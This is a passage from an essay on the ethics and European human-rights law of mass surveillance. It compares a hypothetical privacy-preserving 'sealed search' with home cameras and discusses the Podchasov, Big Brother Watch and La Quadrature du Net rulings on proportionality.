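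| Danger | Cameras in every home | Sealed search, if it infringes rights slightly | Sealed search, if it infringes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that would kill 20 million | Permissible if nothing milder works | Permissible | Permissible |
| Bomb that would kill 50,000 | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |
| Gang violence that would kill 500 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible |

If the danger is the pathogen, people clearly gain from the invention of the sealed search. The government can no longer justify the cameras if the search would work as well, so everyone suffers a hundredth of the harm. If the danger is the bomb, the cameras were never permissible, so the government had to leave everybody alone before the search existed. With the search, people lose some freedom in return for their safety.

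The government may also find many dangers of that size. The combined harm of 30 searches would be less than a third of the cameras', but the combined harm of more than 100 would be greater. The doubt about adding up wrongs to separate people doesn't apply here, because every search would cover the same people. If one search infringes no rights, it seems that ten thousand don't either. Yet most people would presumably object to a government that ran ten thousand secret searches through everyone's records. That suggests either that each search does infringe a right or that people care about more than privacy.

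The table leaves out the response to alarms. If the search has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, looking for one bomber will flag about 60,000 harmless people. If the police entered the home of everyone flagged and found the bomb, they would save fewer than one life per home entered. Someone who would permit a house search to save several hundred people might well forbid it at that rate. A second test with the same error rate and independent errors would leave only about 60 harmless people flagged. Each house search would then save about 800 lives on average. A threshold deontologist could therefore accept the sealed search and still insist on further tests before the police enter any home.

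### Necessity in human-rights law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only if its law provides for this, it has a legitimate aim such as national security, and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, the interference must be proportionate, so a government will find it much harder to justify a harsher method if a milder one would work about as well.

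In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a user of the messaging app Telegram challenged a Russian law that required such services to store everyone's messages for six months, store data about them for a year, and help the security services decrypt the messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that the existence of this law interfered with his rights, whether or not anyone had read his messages. This position is much closer to the republicans' than to Posner's. The Court was particularly concerned that the security services had direct access to the stored messages and didn't have to show anyone a court's authorisation.

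The Court also accepted that Telegram could decrypt its end-to-end encrypted chats only by weakening the encryption for all users. It acknowledged that criminals use encryption, but noted that international bodies had called for ways to investigate them without weakening everyone else's protection. It found the duty to decrypt disproportionate. Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) interprets the judgment as a message to other European governments considering back doors in messaging apps.

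General surveillance doesn't automatically become unlawful when a milder alternative is invented. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered the British programme that Snowden had revealed. The judges didn't reject mass surveillance as such, according to a case summary by the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal organisation. They unanimously found that the British bulk interception regime violated Article 8, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). The faults included the lack of independent authorisation. The programme also violated journalists' right to protect their sources, as Voorhoof explains in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021).

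According to the summary of the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the intrusion increases as bulk interception moves through its stages, so a state needs "end-to-end safeguards". The Court regarded intercepting messages and immediately discarding them as a fairly slight interference, and reading and using them as a more serious one. By this reasoning, a system that checks data and keeps nothing about harmless people would interfere relatively little with their rights, though it would still need safeguards. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the judgment for no longer treating access to the data as "a separate and further interference".

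The Court has continued to object to the storage of everyone's data. Two days after *Podchasov*, it found another violation of Article 8 in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, a case about retaining communications data, IRIS Merlin reports.

In 2020, the European Union's own Court of Justice set stricter conditions in a French case, *La Quadrature du Net*. It allowed states to order the general retention of communications data only for a limited period, and only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. It treated automated analysis of everyone's data as itself an interference with rights, and required a human to re-examine any match before the state acted against the person. A government would struggle to show that a threat from weapons not yet invented was foreseeable in this sense.

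These rulings suggest that compulsory home cameras would be very hard to defend in a European court if a sealed search worked. The search itself would still have to be necessary, and a government might have to explain why it couldn't control the dangerous material instead. But the search only weakens the case for cameras if it works against the same danger. A search for one known combination of purchases would not detect a weapon that nobody has foreseen, so a government that feared such weapons could argue that it had no milder option than cameras.

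### Where the conflict remains

On the access account, and on Menges's, the conflict between rights and prevention disappears for everyone whom a simple detector never flags, but remains for people whom the police search by mistake. On Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's account it shrinks, because each person loses only control over a single unremarkable fact, and preventing a catastrophe could easily justify that loss. For Thomson, much depends on whether the detector is in a supplier's office or on the person's own body. For a republican, the conflict shrinks only as far as other institutions can really stop the operator.

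The difference between a slight infringement and none matters most to absolutists, who make no exception for catastrophe and so need a search that infringes no rights. A threshold deontologist can accept a slight infringement. Sniffer dogs and DNA screening come close to infringing no rights. But a system meant to catch Bostrom's lone plotter, who works with household materials on a weapon nobody has foreseen, would have to read and understand almost everything about everyone. Even someone who agreed with Macnish might then conclude that the teacher had lost her privacy.
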